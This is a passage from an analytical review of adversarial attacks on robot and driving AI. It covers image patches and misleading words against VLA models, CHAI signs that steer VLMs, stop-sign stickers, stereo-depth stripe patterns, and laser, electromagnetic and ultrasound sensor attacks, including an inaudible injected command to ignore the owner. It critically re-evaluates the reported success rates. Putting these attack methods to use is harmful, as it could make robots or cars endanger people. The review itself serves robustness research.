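| Scope and position words made vaguer | White-box | 40.48% | 43.33% | 36.71% | 50.00% | 39.88% |

The object patch imitates a small item that might be on the table, such as a block or a tool. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while Gaussian noise shifts each pixel by a random, usually small amount. The text attacks on this list averaged 39.88% and 82.26%, the lowest and highest averages among VLA-Fool's text attacks. Attacks on both the image and the instruction averaged between 95.56% and 100%.

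Salt-and-pepper noise caused more failures than the optimised object patch, even though it requires no knowledge of the model. Most of its lead came from the Object tasks, where it was 30 points ahead, and the patch did better on the Long tasks. The noise covers the whole image, so an attacker would need control of the camera feed to add it, whereas a patch can be printed. Yan and colleagues chose a middle setting for each kind of noise, and a weaker setting could have put the patch ahead. There is no obvious way to match a noise setting to a patch of a certain size.

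Similarly, among the text attacks, appending random code to the instruction did slightly better than using the model's gradients to choose which words to replace. OpenVLA seems to fail under many kinds of crude disturbance, so a high failure rate is not good evidence that the attacker's optimisation worked.

Yan and colleagues conclude that small, local changes to the image are often more destructive than broad attacks on language. The arm patch's results fit this conclusion, but the object patch had a lower average success rate than either of the two strongest text attacks. The arm patch's 100% success rate is also hard to attribute to its specific pattern. OpenVLA locates its arm from the picture, so any bright pattern stuck to the arm might disrupt this. Yan and colleagues report no test of a random pattern in the same place, which would have checked this possibility. They name UADA as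 their baseline for attacks on the image, but their results table has no row for it.

### How many runs, and how many would have failed anyway

VLA-Fool's results include no clean rate. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of attacks on the instruction, lists the same clean rates for OpenVLA as the UADA study, to the decimal, including failure rates of 20.8% on Goal and 46.3% on Long. The match suggests that both studies took the rates from the same published results.

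Under Gaussian noise, the robot failed slightly less often on the Goal tasks than it did without an attack. Under another kind of noise, it failed 33.33% of the time on the Long tasks, 13 percentage points below the rate without an attack. Noise is unlikely to have improved the robot, so either chance or the way Yan and colleagues counted the runs must explain these results.

They describe five trials for each of the ten tasks in a set, which makes 50 runs, so every failure rate should be a multiple of 2%. Most are not, and nearly all the noise and text results instead fit 42 runs on Spatial, 30 on Object, 42 on Goal and 24 on Long. For example, the 19.05% failure rate for Gaussian noise on Goal is 8 runs out of 42.

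One possible explanation is that Yan and colleagues counted only the runs that the robot completed without an attack. Out of 50 runs, 42 would be a clean success rate of 84% and 24 would be 48%, both fairly close to OpenVLA's usual rates on those sets. The 30 runs on Object fit less well, since 60% is far below the usual 88.4%. If this explanation is right, the noise and text rates exclude runs that would have failed without an attack. Yan and colleagues don't mention any such selection, and they define the failure rate as one minus the success rate.

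The results for the object patch fit 500 runs per set, but not 50 or any of the smaller numbers. The patch and the noise may therefore have gone through different tests, in which case the 9.5-point gap between their averages means very little.

With so few runs, chance matters too. A 50% failure rate has a margin of error of about 15 points with 42 runs and about 20 points with 24. Yan and colleagues also stopped each run after 200 steps, whereas LIBERO's usual limits are between about 220 and 520, so many of the Long tasks should fail even without an attack.

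Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its table:

- The text gives speckle noise an average of 83.3% and calls it particularly effective. The table gives 53.81%, about the same as for several other kinds of noise. The table also has 83.30% for salt-and-pepper noise on the Long tasks, so someone may have copied the wrong number.
- The text gives 83.33% for the random code, and the table 82.26%.
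- The four results for vaguer scope and position words average 42.6%, but the table gives 39.88%.
- The introduction claims failure rates above 60% in all categories of attack, but at least nine of the individual attacks averaged less than that.

Only the first of these changes a conclusion. Together they make small differences between VLA-Fool's attacks hard to trust.

### Failure by construction

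In VLA-Fool, attacks on the image and the instruction together have the highest averages. The part of the table for these attacks has a row and a column for each of LIBERO's four task sets, and the cells where the two match are blank, which suggests that Yan and colleagues paired instructions from one set with scenes from another.

If they did, many of the tasks may have been impossible, because instructions in the Spatial set ask the robot to move a black bowl onto a plate, while typical Object tasks involve groceries and a basket. When told to move a bowl in scenes without one, even a perfect robot would have a failure rate of 100%, as would a robot that sensibly stayed still.

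The paper describes the attack differently, as a search for changes to the image and the words that maximise the misalignment loss. Running the same pairs without that search would show how many of the failures the search causes. Without this comparison, the rates of 95.56% to 100% don't show that attacks on both inputs are the most effective, or even that the optimisation had any effect.

### Correcting for the clean rate

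A clean rate makes it possible to estimate how many trials an attack changed. Let c be the share of trials that go the attacker's way without an attack, and let s be the share of the remaining trials that the attack turns. The attacked rate a is then

a = c + (1 − c) · s

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a robot fails 20 of 100 runs without an attack and 60 of 100 under attack. The attack has caused failures in 40 of the 80 runs that would have succeeded, so the corrected rate is 50%. This calculation assumes that an attack never makes a run succeed that would otherwise have failed. If it sometimes does, the corrected rate is slightly too low.

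The next table applies the correction to CHAI's signs on images that its search had not used, and to a transfer test in which Wang and colleagues pasted patches built on OpenVLA into simulated scenes for LLaRA. The test had four levels of difficulty, and the table shows the highest failure rate at the easiest and hardest levels.

| Result | Clean rate | Attacked rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
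| CHAI on DriveLM, GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.92% | 82% |
| CHAI on DriveLM, InternVL | 33.08% | 51.25% | 27% |
| CHAI on landing, InternVL | 21.88% | 52.22% | 39% |
| CHAI on CloudTrack, InternVL | 15.00% | 66.50% | 61% |
| Patch on LLaRA, easiest tasks | 10.0% | 16.3% | 7% |
| Patch on LLaRA, hardest tasks | 66.2% | 76.4% | 30% |

The correction hardly changes GPT-4o's result but cuts InternVL's on DriveLM by almost half. InternVL's rates for driving and landing differ by one point before the correction and by 12 points after it. The corrected driving rate is still very uncertain because both rates used to calculate it varied widely.

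LLaRA fails 76.4% of the tasks with a patch and about two thirds of them without one. Wang and colleagues describe the increases on LLaRA as significant, but they are modest. There is also no random-noise patch for comparison, so some of the increases may be unrelated to the optimised pattern.

The corrected rate can depend heavily on the baseline. For the black-box version of TMA in the DURA study, the corrected rate is 25% against an empty scene and 5% against the harmless picture.

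The baseline correction doesn't change a success rate of 100%, so the plain difference between the attack and baseline rates is more informative when an attack always succeeds. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the EDPA patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 74.7 percentage points over the clean rate but by only 53.0 points over the rate with random noise.

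Some rates, such as UADA's 43% failure rate on a real robot arm, already exclude failures that occur without an attack, so correcting for those failures again would also be a mistake.

### Other ways of counting success

*SABER* (2026), a black-box attack on VLAs, defines its attack success rate as the clean success rate minus the success rate under attack. OpenVLA completes only 53.7% of the Long tasks without an attack, so an attack that made every run fail would score only 53.7%. The study largely avoids this problem by choosing victim models that complete more than 90% of their tasks. It also measures how much longer the robot's action sequence becomes and how many more constraints the robot violates, which a failure rate does not capture.

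*VLA-Hijack* (2026) instead addresses clean failures through its choice of surrogate. It builds patches on the OpenVLA variant for Spatial tasks, which it says had the lowest clean failure rate of the variants, and argues that this ensures the attack's success comes from the patch and not from a fragile surrogate. But it counts failures on 12 victim models, and a reliable surrogate does not remove those models' ordinary failures. The choice is also questionable, since the usual published figures put OpenVLA's clean failure rate lower on Object than on Spatial.

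Even the clean rate of a single model varies between studies. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO's Object tasks is usually reported as 88.4%, but *VLA-RISK* (described below) reports 72.5%. Differences in fine-tuning, time limits and choice of tasks could all contribute. A clean rate taken from another paper could therefore be wrong by more than 10 points.

### VLA-RISK: words in the image and impossible instructions

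*VLA-RISK*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, introduces a benchmark for comparing attacks on the image with attacks on the instruction. It contains 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes, or individual trials:

- **Direct manipulation** has 80 scenarios and 1,600 episodes, built on LIBERO.
- **Semantic reasoning** has 96 scenarios and 384 episodes, in which a robot chooses a painting from an indirect description.
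- **Autonomous driving** has 120 scenarios and 1,800 episodes, built on recorded drives.

Both kinds of attack target the object, the action or the position. In the image attacks, software adds misleading words to the picture, such as "bottle" on a cup or "open" on a drawer that the robot should close. In the instruction attacks, a small change turns the request into nonsense. The changed request might be for a "red blue cup", for a drawer to move upward, or for a block to go left and right at once.

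The next table gives the robots' success rates on the manipulation and painting tasks, with the published attack success rate in brackets.

| Robot and tasks | Target | Clean | Words in the image | Altered instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, direct manipulation | Object | 72.50% | 31.00% (57.24%) | 55.00% (75.86%) |
| | Action | 57.50% | 21.50% (62.61%) | 46.50% (80.87%) |
| | Position | 82.00% | 39.00% (52.44%) | 71.00% (86.59%) |
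| π0, paintings | Object | 57.81% | 42.19% (27.02%) | 46.88% (81.09%) |
| | Action | 57.81% | 35.94% (37.83%) | 43.75% (75.68%) |
| | Position | 57.81% | 34.38% (40.53%) | 25.00% (43.25%) |
| OpenVLA, paintings | Object | 78.13% | 62.50% (20.00%) | 40.63% (52.00%) |
| | Action | 78.13% | 62.50% (20.00%) | 53.13% (68.00%) |
| | Position | 78.13% | 65.63% (16.00%) | 46.88% (60.00%) |

The success rates for OpenVLA with altered action and position instructions are averages of the paper's detailed results. For these two cases, the main results table repeats π0's figures of 43.75% and 25.00%, which don't match the attack success rates beside them. The detailed results do match those attack success rates.

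Across all the tests, including driving, the published attack success rate averages 63.99% for instructions and 38.91% for images. The paper concludes that attacks on instructions are more damaging. But outside driving, it calculates the two rates in opposite ways:

image attacks: (clean success − attacked success) / clean success

instruction attacks: attacked success / clean success

The image formula is the clean-rate correction written with success rates instead of failure rates. The instruction formula gives the share of success that the robot keeps. The paper uses it because the altered instruction is impossible to follow, so a robot that continues the original task has failed to notice the problem.

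The results of the two formulas always add up to 100% for the same pair of success rates. When the altered position instructions reduced OpenVLA's success on direct manipulation from 82% to 71%, the published attack success rate was 86.59%. The image formula would have given 13.41%. If a robot ignored its instructions completely, the instruction attacks would have a 100% success rate, and several tests have found that VLAs often rely more on the scene than on the instructions.

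The order reverses when the image formula is used for both kinds of attack. Across the nine comparisons in the table, words in the image reduced success by an average of 37%, and altered instructions by 31%. The larger drop doesn't mean image attacks are more dangerous, because the formula also counts it as harm when a robot correctly refuses an impossible request, such as lifting a drawer upward. The two rates measure different faults, so neither ranking is useful.

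The paper also claims that contradictory instructions cause larger relative declines in success than contradictory words in the image. This holds for OpenVLA on the painting tasks, where altered instructions had the larger effect for all three targets. On direct manipulation, however, words in the image cut OpenVLA's success by more than half, while altered instructions cut it by 13% to 24%.

The weakest point among object, action and position differs between models. Misleading action words had the largest effect on OpenVLA in direct manipulation, while misleading position words had the largest effect on π0. On the painting tasks, all three targets affected OpenVLA almost equally. Each painting result comes from only 64 episodes, so differences of a few points between targets may be due to chance.

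Three features of the tests could make the attacks look stronger than they would be elsewhere. The researchers generated several altered instructions for each scene and kept the ones that worked best, so the success rates are for selected attacks. According to its description of the rendering, the benchmark places object labels at the centre of the target object, where the words could hide part of what the robot has to grasp. The results also include no comparison with harmless or meaningless words in the same places.

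The attacks also slowed the robot down when they didn't stop it. In direct manipulation, OpenVLA with misleading words in view took an average of 21 extra steps to finish a task. The action tasks, from LIBERO's Long set, took about 280 steps without an attack, well over the 200 that VLA-Fool allowed.

### VLA-RISK's driving results

The driving tests use OpenEMMA, a system in which a VLM describes the scene and then predicts the car's movements for the next five seconds. The benchmark measures the average distance between the predicted path and the car's actual path. An attack succeeds if it increases this distance by more than a set threshold.

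| Target | Path error, words in the image | Attack success | Path error, altered instruction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.09 m | – | 1.09 m | – |
| Object | 1.69 m | 44.4% | 1.15 m | 33.3% |
| Action | 1.44 m | 66.7% | 1.29 m | 55.6% |
| Position | 1.27 m | 22.2% | 1.25 m | 55.6% |

False object labels increased the average error most, but misleading action words succeeded more often. The labels probably caused a few very large errors, while the action words caused moderate errors that passed the threshold more often. Which attack is worse depends on whether a defender is more concerned about frequent moderate errors or rare large ones.

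All six success rates are multiples of one ninth. That would be unlikely with hundreds of independent episodes, so the benchmark may have scored as few as nine cases for each attack. If so, a single case would change a success rate by 11 percentage points. The tests also run in an open loop, and OpenEMMA receives the car's recent speed and steering angle. It could predict a reasonable path from those numbers without using the navigation command, which may explain why altered commands changed the path so little.

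### Images and instructions in newer models

More recent benchmarks don't settle whether images or instructions are the more vulnerable input. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) disturbs different parts of a robot model's input and output and measures what share of its success rate without disturbances the model keeps, which is 100% minus the corrected failure rate.

| Model | Images disturbed | Language disturbed | Actions disturbed |
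|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.97% | 68.77% | 69.70% |
| UniVLA | 39.49% | 58.18% | 57.10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 51.46% | 49.05% | 58.80% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 60.05% | 57.85% | 58.71% |
| CogACT | 60.98% | 58.73% | 60.70% |
| AVA-VLA | 53.84% | 46.05% | 55.15% |
| TBD-VLA | 63.72% | 55.67% | 65.79% |

Disturbed images harmed π0.5 and UniVLA more than disturbed language did. Disturbed language did more harm to the other five models, though for three of them the gap was under three points.

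Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested vision-language-action models under 17 disturbances of their actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. They found that actions were the most fragile of the four. In *LIBERO-MOR*, however, each of the seven models did worse under at least one other kind of disturbance than under disturbed actions.

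The two benchmarks can disagree without either being wrong, because there is no common scale for comparing different kinds of disturbance, such as changed words and blur. An experimenter who tests a mild version of one and a severe version of the other partly determines the ranking. Comparisons between attack families have the same problem, since there is no shared measure of strength for a patch over 5% of the image and a short printed sentence.

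### Results from the main studies

The table below summarizes the main results. "Queries" means the attacker can test the victim model and see its outputs but not its weights. Every simulator test in the table runs in a closed loop except the one on single images.

| Attack | Victim model | Attacker's access | Setting | What counts as success | Clean rate | Attacked rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
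| Patch, UADA | OpenVLA | White-box | Simulator | Task fails | 23.5% | 100% |
| Patch, UADA | OpenVLA | White-box | Real arm | Task fails, among tasks it could already do | About 0% | 43% |
| Patch, DURA | OpenVLA | Queries | Simulator | Task fails | 23.5% | 86.0% |
| Patch, UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA-OFT | Weights of OpenVLA | Simulator | Task fails | 1.75% | 94.25% |
| Patch, UPA-RFAS | π0 | Weights of OpenVLA | Simulator | Task fails | 8.00% | 14.00% |
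| Patch, OAPA | π0 | Weights of FastWAM | Simulator | Task fails | 7.00% | 75.75% |
| Altered image, FreezeVLA | OpenVLA | White-box | Single simulated images | Robot freezes | 8.3% with random noise | 95.4% |
| Sign, CHAI | GPT-4o | Queries | Recorded street images | Model gives the attacker's answer | 2.08% | 81.92% |
| Sign, CHAI | InternVL | Queries | Recorded street images | Model gives the attacker's answer | 33.08% | 51.25% |
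| Sign, CHAI | GPT-4o | Queries | Photographs from a robot car | Model gives the attacker's answer | 4.28% | 87.76% |
| Words in the image, VLA-RISK | OpenVLA | No weights needed | Simulator | Task fails | 29.3% | 69.5% |
| Image and instruction together, VLA-Fool | OpenVLA | White-box | Simulator | Task fails | Not reported | 95.56% to 100% |
| Altered image, CrossMPI | Six VLMs | Weights of another model | Digital photographs | Model gives a chosen, harmless answer | Not reported | 66.36% |
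| Blurred image, RoboSpoof | Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Camera feed only | Real arms | Model attempts a dangerous task | 27% | 87.7% |

Only a few of these results can be ranked against each other. UADA and DURA were tested on the same victim model in the same simulator, with the same clean rate and definition of success, so it is fair to say UADA causes more failures. The comparison reflects level of access as much as method, because DURA also reaches 100% when it has access to the model's weights.

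Two other pairs of results compare victim models instead of attacks. On the same driving task, CHAI has a corrected success rate of 82% against GPT-4o and 27% against InternVL. UPA-RFAS has a corrected rate of 94% on OpenVLA-OFT and 7% on π0, which fits the evidence that patches transfer best between related models.

The corrected rates for OAPA and UPA-RFAS on π0, 74% and 7%, are not directly comparable because the patches were made with different surrogate models and placed in different positions. When the OAPA study tested both attacks under the same conditions, the corrected rate for UPA-RFAS was 47%, so OAPA's lead is much smaller than it appears in the table.

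Words in the image and UADA both made OpenVLA fail in LIBERO, with corrected rates of 57% and 100% respectively. The comparison is loose because the tasks and clean rates differed and UADA's attacker had access to the model's weights. The gap is large enough that UADA is probably the stronger way to make OpenVLA fail, but it would be unwise to conclude more than that.

The results in the table don't show whether patches are more effective than signs, because the attacks define success differently. A patch succeeds when the robot misses its goal in any way, while CHAI has to produce one particular answer, which is harder. But CHAI's answer doesn't have to lead to any movement. Image jailbreaks succeed when the model accepts a request it should have refused. CrossMPI and VLA-Fool's attacks on both inputs can't be compared with the others without a clean rate.

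The attacked models are also old for this field. Ten of the fourteen rows concern OpenVLA, π0 or GPT-4o, which all date from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT followed in 2025. Newer robot models usually have a much lower clean failure rate. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* lists average clean success rates of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 94.7% for VLA-0, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA. The correction will therefore matter less in future studies of these newer models.

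A model can have a high clean success rate and still be vulnerable to attacks. OpenVLA-OFT completed 92.5% of the undisturbed tasks in *LIBERO-MOR* and 48.6% of the disturbed ones. RoboSpoof, from November 2026, is probably the only row with 2026 models. Its corrected rate for blurred images is 83%, but blur is not an optimised attack, so this is weak evidence of how the same models would respond to a patch or a sign.

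## Attacks on commercial vehicles and on other sensors

Most of the results so far come from simulators, recorded images and research robots. A production car is harder to attack because the attacker rarely has access to its model and because the car may use other sources of information besides its camera. Research on road signs provides the best evidence of how much these obstacles matter. Researchers have attacked sign recognition since at least 2017, and some have tested their attacks on commercially available cars.

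### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used black and white stickers to make an image classifier, to which they had white-box access, label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), optimises one pattern over many views, like the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, but some of the views are real photographs. A mask confines the changes to areas shaped like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore, and a penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce.

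The stickers produced the attacker's label from all 15 test positions, 5 to 40 feet from the sign. They also worked in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The classifier sometimes favored the attacker's label only narrowly. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45°, it gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

The phone had no connection to the car's controls, and the researchers cropped every sign by hand before running the classifier. With rough automatic crops, the attack produced the chosen label about 70% of the time. A real car must also find the sign in the full camera frame, which requires a detector as well as a classifier. The researchers later adapted RP2 to attack detectors.

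*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs made without access to the weights of a commercial car's sign-recognition system consistently fooled it in real driving. A result from one commercial system doesn't show whether the same signs would fool other cars.

### Three attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed UADA, ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but do not disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

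Wang, Xie and colleagues chose three attacks: the detector version of RP2, SIB and FTE. Each uses stickers to stop a car from registering a real sign, and each had already worked in physical tests on models that were not used to develop it. None of the three teams behind the attacks had released its code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt them, using two public detectors as surrogates.

The researchers tested three attacks with two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign, for a total of 30 combinations. They made three drives for each combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The table shows how many combinations worked.

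| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% on research models. Their results also poorly predicted which attack would work, since FTE had the highest published rate but failed on every car. But RP2 worked in every run with one surrogate on car 2, which shows that a commercial system can be easier to fool than a research model.

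Three runs are too few to rule out partial success, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang, Xie and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes sales from all five candidate brands, but they tested only four. By their own sales data, four of the five brands account for between about 19% and 30%, and even that is right only if one model represents everything its maker sells.

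### How a car's memory changes the odds

To find out why the attacks failed so often, the researchers showed each parked car a normal sign for one or three seconds and then hid it. They waited up to a minute, then drove past the place where the sign had been. In every run, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, and they cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing that place. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

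This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works with probability x at each,

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If two attacks each have a 50% chance of working at any given moment, and the moments are independent, an attack that must work at all five moments has a 3.1% chance of success, while one that must work at least once has a 96.9% chance. A study that averaged over individual frames would report 50% for both.

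Wang, Xie and colleagues used a fuller version of these formulas, in which x varies with distance, to recalculate the three attacks' success rates against the models they were built for. RP2's rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. RP2's stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would probably detect the sign before passing it. On models that SIB was not built for, its estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making the model detect a fake one.

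The formulas treat each moment as independent. In practice, an attack will tend to succeed or fail at successive moments alike because the stickers and light are the same, so the true chance of hiding a sign is probably higher than the formulas give. The test at 5 mph may also have favoured the cars, because a slower car has more chances to detect a sign.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. Car 1 was the only one that didn't keep the sign in memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that did keep it. Poor transfer between models probably explains much of the low success rate. The researchers predicted that fake signs would work better but did not test them on the commercial cars.

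### Why a wrong perception need not cause a crash

The commercial test measured what the cars displayed to the driver, not how they drove. A hidden stop sign can cause a crash only if the driver or the driving software relies on the display, another vehicle or a person is in the way, and no other safeguard prevents the collision.

Several parts of a car can correct an error in the camera's data. Tracking over time can smooth out a mistake that lasts only a few frames. A map may already contain the stop sign. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, don't depend on what is printed on a surface. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) points out that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake.

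Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes a majority vote among three sensors. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them, and if they disagree, the lidar decides. Suppose radar and lidar each make a mistake 2% of the time, independently, and an attack always fools the camera. The vote is then wrong whenever either of the other two is wrong:

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%

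If nobody attacked the camera and it also had an error rate of 2%, the vote would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. The other sensors correct about 96% of successful attacks on the camera, but such an attack still makes the car over 30 times more likely to make the wrong decision.

Mobileye also told Ismail that it doesn't see sign attacks such as CHAI as an issue because its system combines several models and safety guardrails. It said the system also uses data from other vehicles and gives less weight to a new sign that they did not follow. The article includes no test of these claims.

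Other sensors can't always replace a camera. Radar can detect a lorry but can't read a speed limit. Wang, Xie and colleagues found 13 major brands with camera-based sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system used any other source of information. A map could supply a permanent speed limit but may not include a temporary one at roadworks.

Correction can also fail when two sensors share a weakness. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that makes an object blend into the background for a pair of cameras. In a full set of driving software, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning, so the later stages didn't correct the error. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on only one lens of a commercial stereo camera was enough to distort its distance estimates.

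Better sensing may not help if the error comes after perception. In CHAI's test with a small robot car, the model described the obstacle correctly but still chose to drive on. More sensors would only have confirmed that the obstacle was there, although a separate safety controller could have stopped the car.

A car that brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle is less likely to hit a pedestrian hidden from its other sensors, but an attacker can make it stop suddenly in traffic by causing a false alarm in just one sensor.

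### Stripes that distort distance

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. For each point in the left image, software looks for the matching point in the right image. The shift between them, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a disparity of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

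Repeated patterns make the match ambiguous. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, the software picks the disparity with the lowest matching cost C, but on a pattern that repeats every s pixels,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n · s) for any whole number n

If stripes on the object in the example repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all match about equally well. They correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, and the software may choose the wrong one.

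Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, tested this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that all of them were vulnerable. In one experiment, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

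The announcement gives no distance errors or success rates, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, simple repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect (the software estimated 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away), and the attack needed a more structured pattern. Both findings can be true if the result depends on the pattern, its position and the software.

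*DepthVanish* (2025) had already described the ambiguity, and *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) had tested patches made of repeated blocks with cameras on a ground vehicle. The university's claim that the vulnerability was previously overlooked is therefore an overstatement. The Florida study's more distinctive point is that ordinary objects, such as a striped fence, can cause the same error without an attacker.

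### Lasers, interference and ultrasound

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. The attacker needs no knowledge of the robot's model and can switch the signal on and off without leaving anything in the scene.

The camera attacks work in different ways:

- **Laser blinding** saturates the image sensor with light.
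- **Light projection** adds a false image to the scene or shines it into the lens.
- **Laser stripes** exploit cameras that read an image row by row, so a flickering laser colours some rows and not others.
- **Electromagnetic stripes** appear when interference with the camera's data connection makes it lose lines of the image.
- **Electromagnetic truncation** uses similar interference to join parts of different frames.
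- **Ultrasound blur** shakes the motion sensor in an image stabiliser, which then corrects for movement that isn't happening.

Ultrasound aimed at a robot's microphone can drown out the owner's instruction, and modulated ultrasound or laser light can add a spoken command that people nearby can't hear. In the study, the added command was to disregard the owner's instruction and stay still.

The researchers recorded the effects of several attacks on real equipment and reproduced them in software, but relied on earlier studies for the laser stripes and the electromagnetic attacks. They then tested four VLAs on LIBERO at three strengths of camera attack, and repeated the attacks physically on a Franka robot arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table gives the average success rate over LIBERO's four task sets under the strongest camera attacks, and the number of successes in ten trials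 on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
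| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False spoken command | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

Lu and colleagues describe the real and simulated results as strongly aligned. That description fits the microphone attacks but not the camera attacks. Under the strongest camera attacks, the four models completed 59% of tasks on average in the simulator but 12 of 240 (5%) on the real arm. With light projection, three of the models barely got worse in the simulator but almost always failed on the real arm.

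The UADA patch test had the opposite result, with the attack weaker on a real arm than in simulation. Simulated results can therefore understate a physical attack's strength as well as overstate it. The models had only an hour of demonstrations from the real setup, which may have made them fragile, and ten trials per result leave a wide margin of error. But neither problem easily explains a gap this large, since π0 and π0-FAST completed all 20 of their attack-free trials.

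The failures on the real arm included dropped objects, collisions, grasping the wrong object and erratic movement, none of which shows that the attacker controlled the arm.

The microphone results add to the evidence on how VLAs use their instructions. Without a usable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of the Object tasks but only 10.2% of the Goal tasks. Fei and colleagues reported no significant drop on Goal for the same model, so a difference between models can't easily explain the conflict.

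OpenVLA-OFT was also the most vulnerable to the false command. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to a component that makes the model follow language more closely. That is plausible, and it suggests that making a model follow its owner's instructions more closely can also make it more likely to follow an intruder's. Their other explanation is that the two OpenVLA models use language-model backbones and the π0 models do not. This is wrong, because π0 is also built on a VLM.

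### Language models in products, and real incidents

CHAI and similar attacks matter most when a model that can read signs also determines how a machine moves. In February 2026, an unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no VLM yet had sole control of a production car. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* reports that cars on sale in Europe use different and often more specialised vision systems, and that the driver must supervise them at all times.

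This evidence is weak because it comes from one anonymous source and a car magazine, and the field may have changed since February. A VLM might already influence some decisions in a production car without having "sole control", for example by interpreting an unusual scene for other software.

Robots seem to be further along in deployment. Lu and colleagues describe VLAs as increasingly deployed in factories, healthcare and households. They cite mainly company web pages, including Figure AI's announcement of Helix, a VLA that controls a humanoid robot. For healthcare, they cite a research paper. These sources show that companies are building products that use VLAs, but not how many are in use or how freely they can act near people.

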